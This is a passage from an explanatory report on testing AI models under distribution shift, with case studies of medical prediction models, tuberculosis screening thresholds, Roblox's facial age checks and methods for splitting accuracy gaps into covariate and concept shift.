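The precision of a depends mostly on how many patients have the outcome. If b is fixed at 1, the margin of error for a is roughly 1.96 / √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of patients and p is the share with the outcome. With 1,000 patients and 100 outcomes, the margin is about 0.2, so a true risk of 10 percent could be estimated as about 8 to 12 percent. The margin is wider if patients' risks vary a lot, and estimating both a and b takes more data.

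### A maternal-risk model in Nigeria

One recent test shows why a hospital should check calibration and subgroups as well as ranking. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that sorts women by their risk during pregnancy. Its developers trained it on Asian benchmark data, and researchers then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. The AUC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.964 to 0.865, which is still good despite the article's title. The accuracy of the stated risks fell more. Expected calibration error, the average distance between the stated risks and the observed frequencies, rose from 0.045 to 0.234, or from about 5 percentage points to about 23.

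The model performed worst for the third of women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUC for them was 0.581, and it raised a false alarm for two thirds of those not at high risk. But this group included only about 127 of the 382 women, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the AUC was 0.430 to 0.732, so the model might have been useless for them or fairly good.

The training data mattered too. Models trained on one public data set had an AUC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while those trained on another had 0.816. A hospital can choose between such models by testing them on its own records. Yesil also reports that simpler models, such as logistic regression, kept their performance better than complex ones. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of intensive care, similarly found that simple models trained only on local data often outperformed complex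 ones trained elsewhere.

### An eye-disease model on new photographs

Futoma and colleagues named eye photographs as the case where a universal model might be possible. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one public collection of photographs to grade diabetic damage to the retina, then applied it unchanged to 1,744 photographs from another. Its sensitivity for disease serious enough to refer to a specialist fell from 92.7 to 35.0 percent, while specificity rose from 93.9 to 96.6 percent. It graded 86 percent of the new photographs as free of disease, but only 58 percent were.

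Some of this was a calibration failure. The model still tended to give diseased eyes higher scores than healthy ones, but nearly all the scores had become tiny. The best cut-off on its probability of referable disease was 0.187 in the original collection and 0.007 in the new one. When Boumeshed and colleagues chose a cut-off using labels from the new collection, sensitivity recovered to 67.6 percent and specificity dropped to 77.7 percent. On these 1,744 photographs, that meant about 149 more cases found and about 243 more false alarms. They chose the cut-off on four fifths of the photographs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the parts so that no photograph was used to set the cut-off applied to it.

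The rest of the loss came from poorer ranking. The AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.795, and changing the cut-offs cannot restore it. New cut-offs recovered only about a third of the fall in the main measure of agreement with the human grades.

The same study shows why a clinic should test the exact version and set-up it will use. An earlier version of the researchers' software skipped a contrast adjustment on the new photographs, and its sensitivity on them was only 21.9 percent. Boumeshed and colleagues also trained four copies of the model in the same way from different random starting points. The copies did about equally well on the original collection, but on the new one their sensitivity ranged from 16.0 to 35.0 percent.

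This was a small, standard model trained on 2,930 photographs, many of them duplicates, and the two collections may have used different grading rules. A commercial product trained on far more data might well perform better on a new population. The result is stronger evidence against relying on a high score from the original population than against the possibility of an eye-screening model that works for every population.

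### From Oxford to Vietnam

*Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested models at two hospitals in Vietnam that had been trained on patients in Oxford to detect COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests. The models used only measurements that the Vietnamese hospitals also recorded. On later Oxford patients and at three other British hospital trusts, the AUC stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. In Ho Chi Minh City the best model's AUC was 0.577, and in Hanoi it was 0.515, close to chance. External validation at the three British trusts would have given a Vietnamese hospital false reassurance. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found the same pattern for X-ray models, which performed almost as well at another British trust but poorly on international data.

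The cut-off also performed differently in the new population. Yang and colleagues had set it to catch 85 percent of cases. In Ho Chi Minh City it caught 91 percent, but it also flagged 86 percent of the patients who didn't have COVID-19 (a specificity of 14 percent).

Recalibration can't repair a ranking that poor, so the researchers retrained. They compared a model trained from scratch on patients in Ho Chi Minh City with the Oxford model after further training on those patients (transfer learning).

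| Model | AUC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUC in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Trained only in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Oxford model, further trained in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |

Starting from the British data helped the local model, which is some support for the broad-data view. But it didn't help everywhere. A model trained only on Hanoi patients did about as well in Hanoi (0.662) as the Oxford model did after further training there (0.650).

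The comparison also mixes a change of country with a change of hospital type. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care at hospitals for infectious diseases, where 65 to 75 percent had COVID-19, compared with 4 to 12 percent at the British sites. Many of the Vietnamese patients without COVID-19 had illnesses such as bacterial pneumonia. As Yang and colleagues point out, telling COVID-19 from pneumonia is harder than telling it from a broken leg. Testing in a British intensive care unit might have shown a similar fall. The data may also have contained errors. One haemoglobin value, 11 grams per litre, was so low that someone may have entered it in the wrong units.

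A hospital in Hanoi can reject the unchanged model without knowing which of these explanations is right. This is a practical advantage of local testing over estimation and bounds, which both require the developer to know what kind of shift has occurred. But the next hospital can learn very little from the Hanoi result without an explanation for it.

### Cut-offs for tuberculosis software

Local testing is already official advice for software that reads X-rays for tuberculosis. The World Health Organization (WHO) rejects a single threshold score, partly because the same software at the same threshold varied substantially in accuracy between settings. Many of the products come with no recommended threshold. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against the disease, says in its guidance on choosing a threshold that performance in a given population is "impossible to predict precisely",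 and it recommends collecting local data.

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021) sets out a study for this purpose. A programme takes X-rays of local people, scores them with the software, and tests the same people for tuberculosis bacteria. It can recruit everyone who comes for screening, or recruit people known to have the disease and people without it separately. An online tool then calculates the sensitivity, specificity, number of missed cases, number of false alarms and cost of confirmatory tests for each possible cut-off.

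Suppose that a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 2 percent have tuberculosis, and that its local study gives these results for two cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Confirmatory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 60% | 190 | 4,110 |
| High | 85% | 80% | 170 | 2,130 |

The low cut-off finds 20 more cases for 1,980 more tests, or 99 tests for each extra case. A programme with 2,500 tests has to use a cut-off close to the high one.

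Few programmes may be able to run such a study. The Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD)* lists it alongside less demanding strategies, including adjusting the cut-off as results come in and choosing one cut-off and keeping it. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, call WHO's study the most rigorous approach but say it may be impractical for some programmes. They tried a simpler approach in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila where a mobile truck took X-rays.

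Radiologists there had been referring 35 percent of people (224 of 641) for a laboratory test. The team ran the software on X-rays from that period and set the cut-off at 25 on a scale of 0 to 100, which would refer the same share. Two weeks after the launch the software was referring 37.5 percent, so the team raised the cut-off to 28. Eight months later it was referring 32.6 percent, and 4.9 percent of everyone screened had confirmed tuberculosis. After talking to staff and health officials, the team raised the cut-off to 32. Referrals then fell below 25 percent, and the share with confirmed disease was 4.2 percent. In about a year the project screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

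If the people screened before and after the last change were alike, the change avoided at least 76 referrals for every 1,000 people screened and may have reduced the number of cases detected by about seven. The Manila method is a sensible way to manage a laboratory's workload, but it only partly tests accuracy because it can't establish the software's sensitivity. People with no symptoms and a score below the cut-off didn't routinely get a laboratory test, so nobody knows how many cases the software missed. That matters in the Philippines, where 26 percent of the cases in a national survey had no symptoms. Matching the radiologists' referral rate doesn't solve this problem, since the software could refer the same number of people but the wrong ones.

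### Populations that can't supply the labels

Critics object that many populations are too small or too poor for a proper test. A screening programme that needs 6,900 people to measure sensitivity may serve an island with 5,000. A clinic without an eye specialist has nobody to provide the correct diagnoses to test the software against, yet such clinics would gain most from software that reads eye photographs. If every release required a full local study, companies would have good reason to skip small markets, and people there would get neither the product nor the data that might improve it. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), who support local testing, warn in *Generalisability through local validation* that repeatedly leaving data-poor regions out of AI research may perpetuate global health inequity.

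One reply is that several hospitals or neighbouring countries could pool labelled cases in a test set, kept by a health ministry or university, and try each new product on it. If ten products use one set of 2,000 cases, the cost per product is a tenth of what it would be with separate studies. WHO hopes that its standard tuberculosis protocol will produce comparable data from many settings. Futoma and colleagues expect that hospital A's system might work at a neighbouring specialist hospital with very similar practices. The ministry or university would have to hide the shared set from developers, who could otherwise train on it, and update it as patients and equipment change.

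Sharing a test set works only if the places are alike in the ways that matter. Youssef and colleagues point out that no validated measure exists of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients can still differ in equipment and in how they organise care. They would therefore want a pilot even where a product has done well in a similar population. A shared test set is still much closer to a local test than a study from another continent is.

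The other reply is that a small test is better than none. With 200 patients and 20 outcomes, a hospital can keep b at 1 and estimate only a. The estimate for a patient whose true risk is 10 percent could then fall anywhere between about 6.5 and 15 percent. The uncorrected model in the label shift example made a much larger error, estimating a 50 percent risk for patients whose true risk was 7.5 percent. A small sample is enough to correct an error that large, but not to fine-tune a model that is nearly right.

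Small tests are also good at catching severe failures. Suppose a clinic tries the eye-disease model on 20 patients with referable disease and rejects the model if it detects 12 or fewer of them. If the model still had its original sensitivity of 92.7 percent, the chance of rejecting it by mistake would be less than 1 in 10,000. If its sensitivity had fallen to 35 percent, the clinic would reject it more than 99 percent of the time. The same 20 patients couldn't show whether the model is good enough for wide use, because detecting 18 of 20 is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent.

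This answers much of the objection, since most places that can use a product can also find 20 patients and pay a visiting specialist to examine them. It doesn't help with rare diseases, where even 20 cases may take years to collect, or with small groups within a population. In those cases, a clinic has to weigh a product of uncertain accuracy against the care that patients get now. A model that finds two thirds of serious eye disease could be worth using where patients would otherwise get no examination, provided that staff don't tell people with negative results that their eyes are healthy.

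## The view that a product should be released in stages and watched

Supporters of staged release want a pilot before any general launch because they think no test, however local, can show everything that will happen once people depend on a product. A pilot reveals uses that nobody thought to test. It also limits the harm a flaw can do. If a flaw hurts one user in 1,000, a release to 10 million people hurts 10,000, while a pilot with 10,000 users hurts about 10. The age checks on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, are a recent example of both the method and its limits.

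### Roblox's age checks

Several American states have sued Roblox for doing too little to protect children from predators. The company now requires an age check before users can chat. Few young children have an official identity document, so most of them take a video selfie, and software from the company Persona estimates their age from it. Unlike face recognition, covered earlier, facial age estimation doesn't try to identify the person.

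The age estimate determines whom a user can chat with. In a spring 2026 response to the British regulator Ofcom, Roblox said that 13- to 15-year-olds can chat with people aged 9 to 17, and adults with anyone aged 16 or over. Trusted friends are an exception. Mistakes in both directions are therefore dangerous. A 20-year-old estimated to be 15 can chat with nine-year-olds, and a 13-year-old estimated to be 18 can chat with adults.

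Roblox began requiring the checks in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in early December 2025 and started extending them worldwide about a month later. Roblox's *A New Era of Safety* reported that more than 50 percent of daily users in the three pilot countries had completed a check. It also gave a mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true age, of 1.4 years for users under 18, but that figure came from tests by a British certification company, not from the pilot. The announcement gave no error rates from the pilot, overall or by group, and neither did the next month's update, Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026), or the published version of the response to Ofcom.

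Users had already complained before the checks became compulsory. In November 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) collected posts from people who said the software had got their age wrong, including a 17-year-old it had put at 21 and a 20-year-old it had placed in the 13-and-over group. Less than a week after the worldwide release began, Wired reported that the system was classing some children as adults and some adults as children. Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck* describes one child who fooled it by drawing a moustache and stubble on his face. 9to5Mac's *Act surprised* recounts that Wired also found people on eBay selling age-verified accounts for children as young as nine, for as little as 4 dollars. Roblox replied that nobody should expect the system to be flawless overnight, and that some children had ended up in the 21-and-over group because their parents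 had done the check for them.

These stories don't show how often the software is wrong. Tens of millions of people had completed a check, so even a very low error rate would produce thousands of complaints. But the stories support the argument for trying products on real users, since a laboratory test on photographs of people of known age would not have revealed the parents' mistake or the trade in accounts. They also reflect less well on this pilot, because either a month in three countries didn't reveal the problems or Roblox expanded before fixing them.

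Roblox has since described several ways to correct a mistake. Users whom the software puts at 18 or older can redo the check once, parents can correct a child's age once, and an identity document can settle a user's age. Roblox also looks for people whose behaviour in games doesn't fit their recorded age and asks them to take another check. Some people who need a correction may still not get one. e-Enfance's *Roblox launches Roblox Kids and Roblox Select* describes a mother who contacted the French child protection association's helpline because the software had taken her son for an adult. This had bypassed her parental controls, and she had found no way to appeal.

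Ofcom asked Roblox to assess the results of the age checks. Roblox answered that it had evaluated the technology carefully before releasing it but was still assessing the overall impact because the feature was so new. By then the checks had been compulsory worldwide for about three months.

### What an average error hides

Mean absolute error is a poor measure of how well a system enforces an age limit. Suppose two programs estimate the ages of children who have just turned 15. One overestimates every child's age by 1.4 years. The other overestimates by 1 year for 90 percent of the children and by 5 years for the remaining 10 percent. Both have a mean absolute error of 1.4 years, but only the second program classifies any of the children as adults.

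Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, make the same criticism of this measure. They tested six commercial prototypes for NIST, not including Persona's software, on about 11 million photographs. One of their tests copies a rule for selling alcohol, under which anyone who looks younger than 25 has to show proof of age. A 17-year-old whose age the software estimates at 25 or older gets through without showing proof. The table shows the percentage of male 17-year-olds who got through, by region of birth, in photographs from American immigration offices.

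| Prototype | Eastern Europe | East Asia | West Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermalog | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Incode | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Neurotechnology | 6 | 36 | 84 |
| ROC | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Unissey | 4 | 26 | 14 |
| Yoti | 0.3 | 3.6 | 8 |

Incode's rate for West Africans was about 17 times its rate for Eastern Europeans, a larger ratio than Neurotechnology's. But Incode's rate for West Africans was still lower than Neurotechnology's rate for Eastern Europeans, so a company that compared only the ratios would have chosen the product that was worse for both groups.

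A pilot in the wrong place could easily miss such a gap, as the average hid group B's errors in the earlier example. If 99 percent of the 17-year-old men in a pilot came from Eastern Europe and 1 percent from West Africa, the Neurotechnology prototype would let through 6.8 percent of them. In a country where 90 percent of the 17-year-old men came from West Africa, it would let through about 76 percent.

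The company also can't assume that the group to worry about is the same for every product. Dermalog's prototype let through 31 percent of 17-year-old women born in Eastern Europe, compared with 13 percent of those born in East Africa and 4 percent of Eastern European men.

Newer software is better, and the differences between groups are shrinking. Biometric Update reports that in NIST's May 2026 results, the developer Innovatrics had brought its mean absolute error for East African men and women below 3.5 years. The lowest false positive rate in the test with the age-25 rule was 1.7 percent. In October 2024 it was 2.4 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. Each rate has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so that improvement could be due to chance. A company planning a pilot would still need the results by group for the version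 it plans to use.

### The Australian trial

Before the pilot, Persona's software had taken part in a large trial commissioned by the Australian government. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025) lists among its headline findings that systems performed "broadly consistently across demographic groups, including Indigenous populations". The more detailed volume on age estimation, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025), is more cautious. It reports no consistent or statistically significant evidence of worse performance for First Nations users, but it also calls its subgroup samples inadequate, and with a small enough sample even a large gap won't be statistically significant. It also reports that the software's training data underrepresent Indigenous people.

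The evidence on skin colour was stronger, with more than 2,200 tests on people with the two darkest of six skin types and about 10,000 on those with the two lightest. Mean absolute error was 3.01 years for the darkest types, 2.60 for the middle ones and 2.55 for the lightest. The Age Check Certification Scheme judged this acceptable under a rule borrowed from American employment practice, which it took to mean that each group's error should be between 0.80 and 1.25 times the average. This standard is lenient. Software with an error of 2 years for two groups and 2.8 for the third would pass, because the third group's error would be only 1.24 times the average, even though it would be 40 percent larger than the others'.

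The comparison also used the average error, which can hide large overestimates. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* quotes the trial's own report as acknowledging more false positives for people with darker skin and for those aged 16 to 20.

The Guardian later analysed the trial's public data by ethnic background, which the report had not done. The newspaper found that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or South-East Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Tony Allen, who directed the trial, welcomed the analysis. He said that the team had helped the journalists understand the data and had not reported everything that could be derived from it. The Guardian's finding on Indigenous people relies on the same small samples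 as the trial's, so the data don't support a confident claim of equal performance for Indigenous Australians or establish the size of any gap.

Age may matter as much as ethnicity for Roblox, which reported that 35 percent of its age-checked daily users were under 13. Across all the software in the trial, mean absolute error was about 3.3 years for children aged 10 to 12 and 2.15 years for those aged 16 and 17. Persona did better than most, and Paravision, which supplied the age estimation technology in Persona's entry, puts its error at 1.56 years and calls this the best result in the trial. But Persona's error ranged from 0.86 to 3.31 years across groups of participants, and its accuracy varied more for children under 13.

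### How much a pilot can show

Sometimes a pilot ends without a single known failure. To see what that proves, suppose that it has n users and that the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A developer who has seen no failures among n users can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

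With 10,000 users, the limit is 0.03 percent, or 3 in 10,000. But if 1 percent of users belong to a particular group, the pilot includes only 100 of them, and the limit for that group is 3 percent. The product could fail one in every 33 people in the group, and the developer might well not know. Lowering the group's limit to 0.1 percent would require 3,000 of its members in the pilot, which means 300,000 users in total if the developer doesn't recruit from the group specifically.

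The rule assumes that the developer hears about every failure. If users report only one failure in ten, 100 users without a reported failure provide only as much evidence as 10, and the limit for the group rises to about 30 percent. Underreporting is likely with age checks. An adult who wants to talk to children won't complain that the software classified him as a 14-year-old, and a 15-year-old who gains access to adult conversations may not complain either.

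Roblox said in February 2026 that 45 percent of its 144 million daily users, or about 65 million people, had completed an age check. Even a group making up 1 percent of them would have about 650,000 members. But the company doesn't know their true ages, which is why it introduced the checks. It would also need to know which group each person belongs to.

Uptake figures cannot replace this information. By August 2026 the share of daily users who had completed a check had risen to 57 percent, but the number of daily users had fallen to 123 million, according to Outlook Respawn's *Roblox Advances Safety Goals While Expanding AI Team* (2026). That makes about 70 million checked users, an increase of only 5 million. Some people may have left because the software got their age wrong, and the figures would no longer include them.

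A company can get better evidence by auditing a random sample of users from each group. It would ask them to confirm their age another way, such as with an identity document or through a parent, and compare the answer with the software's estimate. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the company would also have to report how many refused. Privacy makes such audits harder. Roblox says it deletes the images immediately after processing, which protects children but prevents anyone from checking later which faces the software got wrong. An audit would have to ask volunteers for permission to keep their images longer. The *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, focused on access to data for training and testing because problems with it were so prominent in the government's research on age checks.

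### Where to hold the pilot

Even a large and careful pilot can mislead if the places in it are unusual. The economist Hunt Allcott showed this in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), a study of an American programme that sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The programme had 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households, so the results at each site were reliable. But predictions based on the first 10 sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, even after Allcott used detailed household data to adjust for differences.

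One reason was that electricity companies in more environmentally minded areas tended to join early, and their customers responded more strongly to the reports. Companies that joined early also tended to start with the households that used the most energy, which had the most to save. Adding more households at the first 10 sites would have made the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

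An AI company can easily make the same mistake. The first hospital to volunteer for a pilot probably has enthusiastic staff, good equipment and well-organised records. A technology company may prefer to begin where its support staff speak the language and most users have recent phones. Good results in such places are weak evidence that the product will work in a hospital with old scanners or a country where most people have cheap cameras.

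Political pressure can also influence the choice. Roblox made nine safety commitments to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, in September 2025, and age estimation began there in December, according to Clayton Utz's *Social media minimum age restrictions*. That was a good reason to start in Australia, but it didn't make Australia representative of the platform's users. All three pilot countries are wealthy and have populations of mostly European descent. When Roblox introduced new accounts for children in June 2026, it again began with a few countries, this time including Indonesia, according to Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts*. This was a better selection for a product that relies on facial age estimation, particularly given the Guardian's findings about South-East Asian faces.

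A company can reduce site-selection bias by choosing places that differ from one another, including at least one where it expects the product to do badly. It can avoid the bias altogether by releasing the product to a random 1 percent of users everywhere, which for Roblox would have meant about 1.4 million people. But a random release suits some products better than others. Roblox's chat rules depend on knowing the ages of both people in a conversation, so they would have worked poorly if only 1 percent of users had had their ages checked.

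### Watching each group and knowing when to stop

A company that decides what counts as failure only after seeing the results will be tempted to keep going. Supporters of staged release therefore want it to set the rules beforehand. For an age check, a plan could look like this:

1. Choose the groups to watch, such as combinations of age band, sex and region, and the highest acceptable error rate for each.
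2. Audit 100 randomly chosen users in each group at every stage.
3. Stop expanding if the number of errors in any group reaches a set limit, and audit more people in that group.
4. If the larger audit confirms the problem, withdraw the product from the people it affects or change how it treats them.
5. Move to the next stage only when every group has passed.

Suppose that the highest acceptable error rate is 5 percent and the company stops when it finds 10 or more errors among 100 people. If a group's true error rate is 5 percent, the company has about a 3 percent chance of stopping by mistake. If the true rate is 15 percent, it will stop about 94 percent of the time. A true rate of 8 percent would usually go unnoticed, so a plan meant to catch it reliably would need larger audits.

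False alarms add up when a company watches many groups. If 20 groups all have a true error rate of exactly 5 percent, the chance that at least one of them triggers a stop is about 44 percent. That chance rises if the company repeats the audit every week, so the plan calls for a larger audit before any withdrawal. Ignoring small groups would also reduce false alarms, but the overall average hides problems in those groups.

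Withdrawing a product isn't always safe. If Roblox had switched off its age checks, adults could again have talked to children under the old chat rules. A safer response would be to keep the checks but, for the affected group, stop relying on the selfie alone and limit chat to trusted friends until an identity document or a parent has confirmed the user's age. That protects children in the group but burdens the people for whom the software works worst. In medicine, the equivalent would be for a doctor to review every case from the affected group, which is possible only if there are enough doctors.

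Letting people try again helps only if the errors are random. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the six age-estimation prototypes on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily for years. All six overestimated his age in nearly every picture, often by about five years. Someone whose age is consistently overestimated would probably get a wrong answer from a second selfie too, and would need a different kind of check.

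### New users or faulty data

Audits take time, so companies also watch the data coming into a product and the answers coming out. Suppose a company launches an age check in a new country and updates its app in the same week, and the share of users the software estimates to be under 13 rises from 35 to 45 percent. The new users may be younger, or the update may blur the images, which smooths skin and makes people look younger.

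The right response depends on which explanation is true. If the new users really are younger, the software may be working correctly. If the update is at fault, the company should repair it rather than raise all the age estimates to compensate. The raised estimates would be wrong for everyone whose app still worked and, after the repair, for everyone else too.

The company can separate the explanations by comparing users of the old and new versions of the app within one country, and users of the same version across countries. It can also send a fixed set of photographs of people of known age through the live system every day. If the estimates for those photographs change, the new users can't be the reason.

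Leest and colleagues' music-streaming experiment showed how recording faults can spoil a forecast. They recommend keeping a record of each step that turns raw data into a model's inputs, so that engineers can see which step has changed. They also warn that the size of a change in the data is a poor guide to how much it will harm a model. Losing a whole group of columns may hardly affect the model, while a short delay in updating another column may make it much worse. After an alarm about the data, engineers should therefore test the product's accuracy before deciding on a repair or withdrawal.

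A release to new users often brings poorer data too. In NIST's tests, the Dermalog prototype's age estimates for 18- to 24-year-olds had a mean absolute error of 3.3 years in photographs from immigration offices and 5.1 years in webcam photographs from border crossings, where the contrast was lower and people often weren't facing the camera. Accuracy could drop similarly in a country where many people have old phones, even if their faces were no harder for the software to assess. A better camera guide in the app might then help more than new training data.

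### Early users bear the risk

Critics object that staged release makes some people test subjects for the benefit of others. The objection is strongest for children, who can't give meaningful consent. In demands to technology companies, quoted in Roblox's response, Ofcom called for "an end to product testing on children" and said it expected platforms to assess the risks of significant updates before deploying them. Roblox replied that it shares the aim of not using children to test unassessed products and reviews risks before major launches.

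Supporters reply that somebody always has to be first, and that a company that releases a product everywhere at once is experimenting on all its users. Early users may also be the first to benefit, as Australian children were if the checks kept some adults away from them in December.

This is a good argument for running a pilot before a general release, but it doesn't justify skipping earlier tests. A company can find the worst failures with the silent runs and small local tests described earlier. It can then begin the pilot with adult volunteers, give them a quick way to correct mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. Roblox did have a voluntary period before it made the checks compulsory.

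A fair pilot also has to produce information that protects the people who get the product later. Roblox's pilot is hard to defend on this point from what the company has published, because uptake figures don't show whether the software works for children in Ghana or Indonesia. Outsiders have had to do some of the checking. Bloomberg's *Roblox Under Australian Scrutiny Amid Child-Grooming Concern* (2026) reported that eSafety announced in February 2026 that it would test whether Roblox was keeping its promises. Its tests found that adults could still send connection requests to young Australian children without parental consent, according to Reuters' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026). The gap was in the platform's other protections rather than its age estimates, but it appeared in one of the countries where the age checks had begun. Bitdefender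 reports that in August the company agreed to stronger safeguards and to an external audit that includes its age estimation technology, though it maintains that it complies with Australian law.

How much risk early users should bear also depends on how soon a failure shows and whether anyone can undo it. An adult who loses access to chat notices at once and can show an identity document to regain access. A child manipulated by an adult may tell nobody for months, and a patient whose cancer a product has missed may not find out for years. A one-month pilot would look successful in both cases. When failures are slow to appear and hard to reverse, most of the evidence has to come from tests before release, such as checking a sample of the patients the software classifies as healthy.

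## Do new users differ only in what they bring, or do the right answers differ too?

How much a company can learn before release without local labels depends on how the new users differ from the old ones. If a lender's applicants in a new country are younger and poorer than at home, but applicants with identical files are equally likely to repay in both countries (covariate shift), the lender can forecast its model's accuracy from unlabelled applications. If applicants with identical files default twice as often in the new country (concept shift), the lender can't tell from the files and has to find out who defaulted.

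The other views also depend on whether the right answers differ between populations. If the answers are the same everywhere, broader data should bring a developer closer to a single model that suits everyone, and the joint error in Ben-David and colleagues' bound can be small. If they differ, someone has to collect labels in each place, in a local test or a pilot.

### Splitting a gap into its parts

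Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show how to calculate what each kind of shift contributes to a performance gap. They compare the product's errors in the two populations on the kinds of people that both contain. If the target population includes people over 80 and the source population has none, nobody can say how the product would have done on over-80s at home. So they construct a shared mix, in which the share of each kind of person x is proportional to

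p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

As in reweighting, p refers to the source population and q to the target population. The result is large only for people who are common in both. The calculation then uses four error rates:

- A is the error rate in the source population.
- B is the error rate on the shared mix, with the source population's answers.
- C is the error rate on the shared mix, with the target population's answers.
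- D is the error rate in the target population.

The gap is D − A, which equals

(B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

The middle term measures concept shift, because the mix of people stays the same and only the answers change. The outer terms measure covariate shift. B − A is large when the product does worse on people found in both populations than on its usual source cases. D − C is large when the target population has many people who are rare in the source population and the product does badly on them.

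Take a product with these figures:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source population | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target population | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate in source population | 5% | 15% |
| Error rate in target population | 5% | 25% |

The formula gives young and old people equal weight, so the shared mix is half young and half old. The four error rates are A = 7, B = 10, C = 15 and D = 21 percent. Of the 14-point gap between A and D, 5 points come from concept shift (C − B) and 9 from covariate shift (3 from B − A and 6 from D − C).

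A forecast could be off by more than those 5 points. Reweighting the source cases to match the target population would predict an error rate of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 13 percent, which is 8 points too low. The miss is larger because the concept shift affects only old people, who make up 80 percent of the target population but half of the shared mix. The split is therefore better for finding the cause of a gap than for judging how far off a forecast would have been.

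With real records, Cai and colleagues use a classifier like the one in reweighting to get the weights for the shared mix. Because calculating C and D requires labelled cases from the target population, the method can explain a gap only after someone has measured it. It needs far fewer labelled cases than training a new model would.

Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. They withheld people's education, which affects employment and is higher on average in Maryland. The model was 70 percent accurate in West Virginia and 61 percent accurate in Maryland. Concept shift accounted for 6.3 points of the drop, with a standard error of about one point, and the two covariate terms accounted for 0.8 and 1.4 points. After the researchers added education and retrained the model, still using only West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland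 was 70 percent. As with the driving system that has no data on which country it is in, a concept shift can turn into a covariate shift once the model receives the missing fact. The researchers knew which fact was missing because they had withheld it, but a developer has to guess.

The remedy for covariate shift can also depend on whether a group is missing from the training data or only underrepresented. A second employment model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, lost about 17 points of accuracy on the general population, almost all because its training data included no older people. Reweighting can't help there, so Cai and colleagues added older people to the training data, which raised accuracy from 66 to 73 percent. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent.

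They also used satellite images from different years to examine a training method that makes two populations look alike to a neural network. With ordinary training, covariate shift in the network's internal features explained the whole gap of about 7 points. With this method, covariate shift explained only 1.7 points, but concept shift rose from about zero to 5.3 points, and the total hardly changed. This is the trade-off between divergence and joint error described earlier, measured on real data.

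### Evidence from census and traffic records

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this split to five collections of census and traffic records. They trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations and examined 169 moves, mostly between American states, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Concept shift caused most of the drop in 80 percent of these moves according to the paper's introduction, and in 87 percent according to its results section. The table gives seven examples they chose to show a range of shifts. The last column shows how closely different models' source and target accuracies fit a straight line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

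| Prediction and move | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from concept shift | Fit to a line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
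| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The results in the last column are a problem for a company that relies on accuracy on the line. In the two rows where covariate shift dominates, the model that did better on the source population usually did better on the target population too. In the other five rows this was much less reliable, so a company couldn't count on its source test even to pick the better model.

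An expanded version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), covers eight data sets and 172 pairs of populations. Concept shift was again the most common kind. Models trained to withstand a range of possible shifts did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of model family and settings mattered more than the size of the shift the training allowed for.

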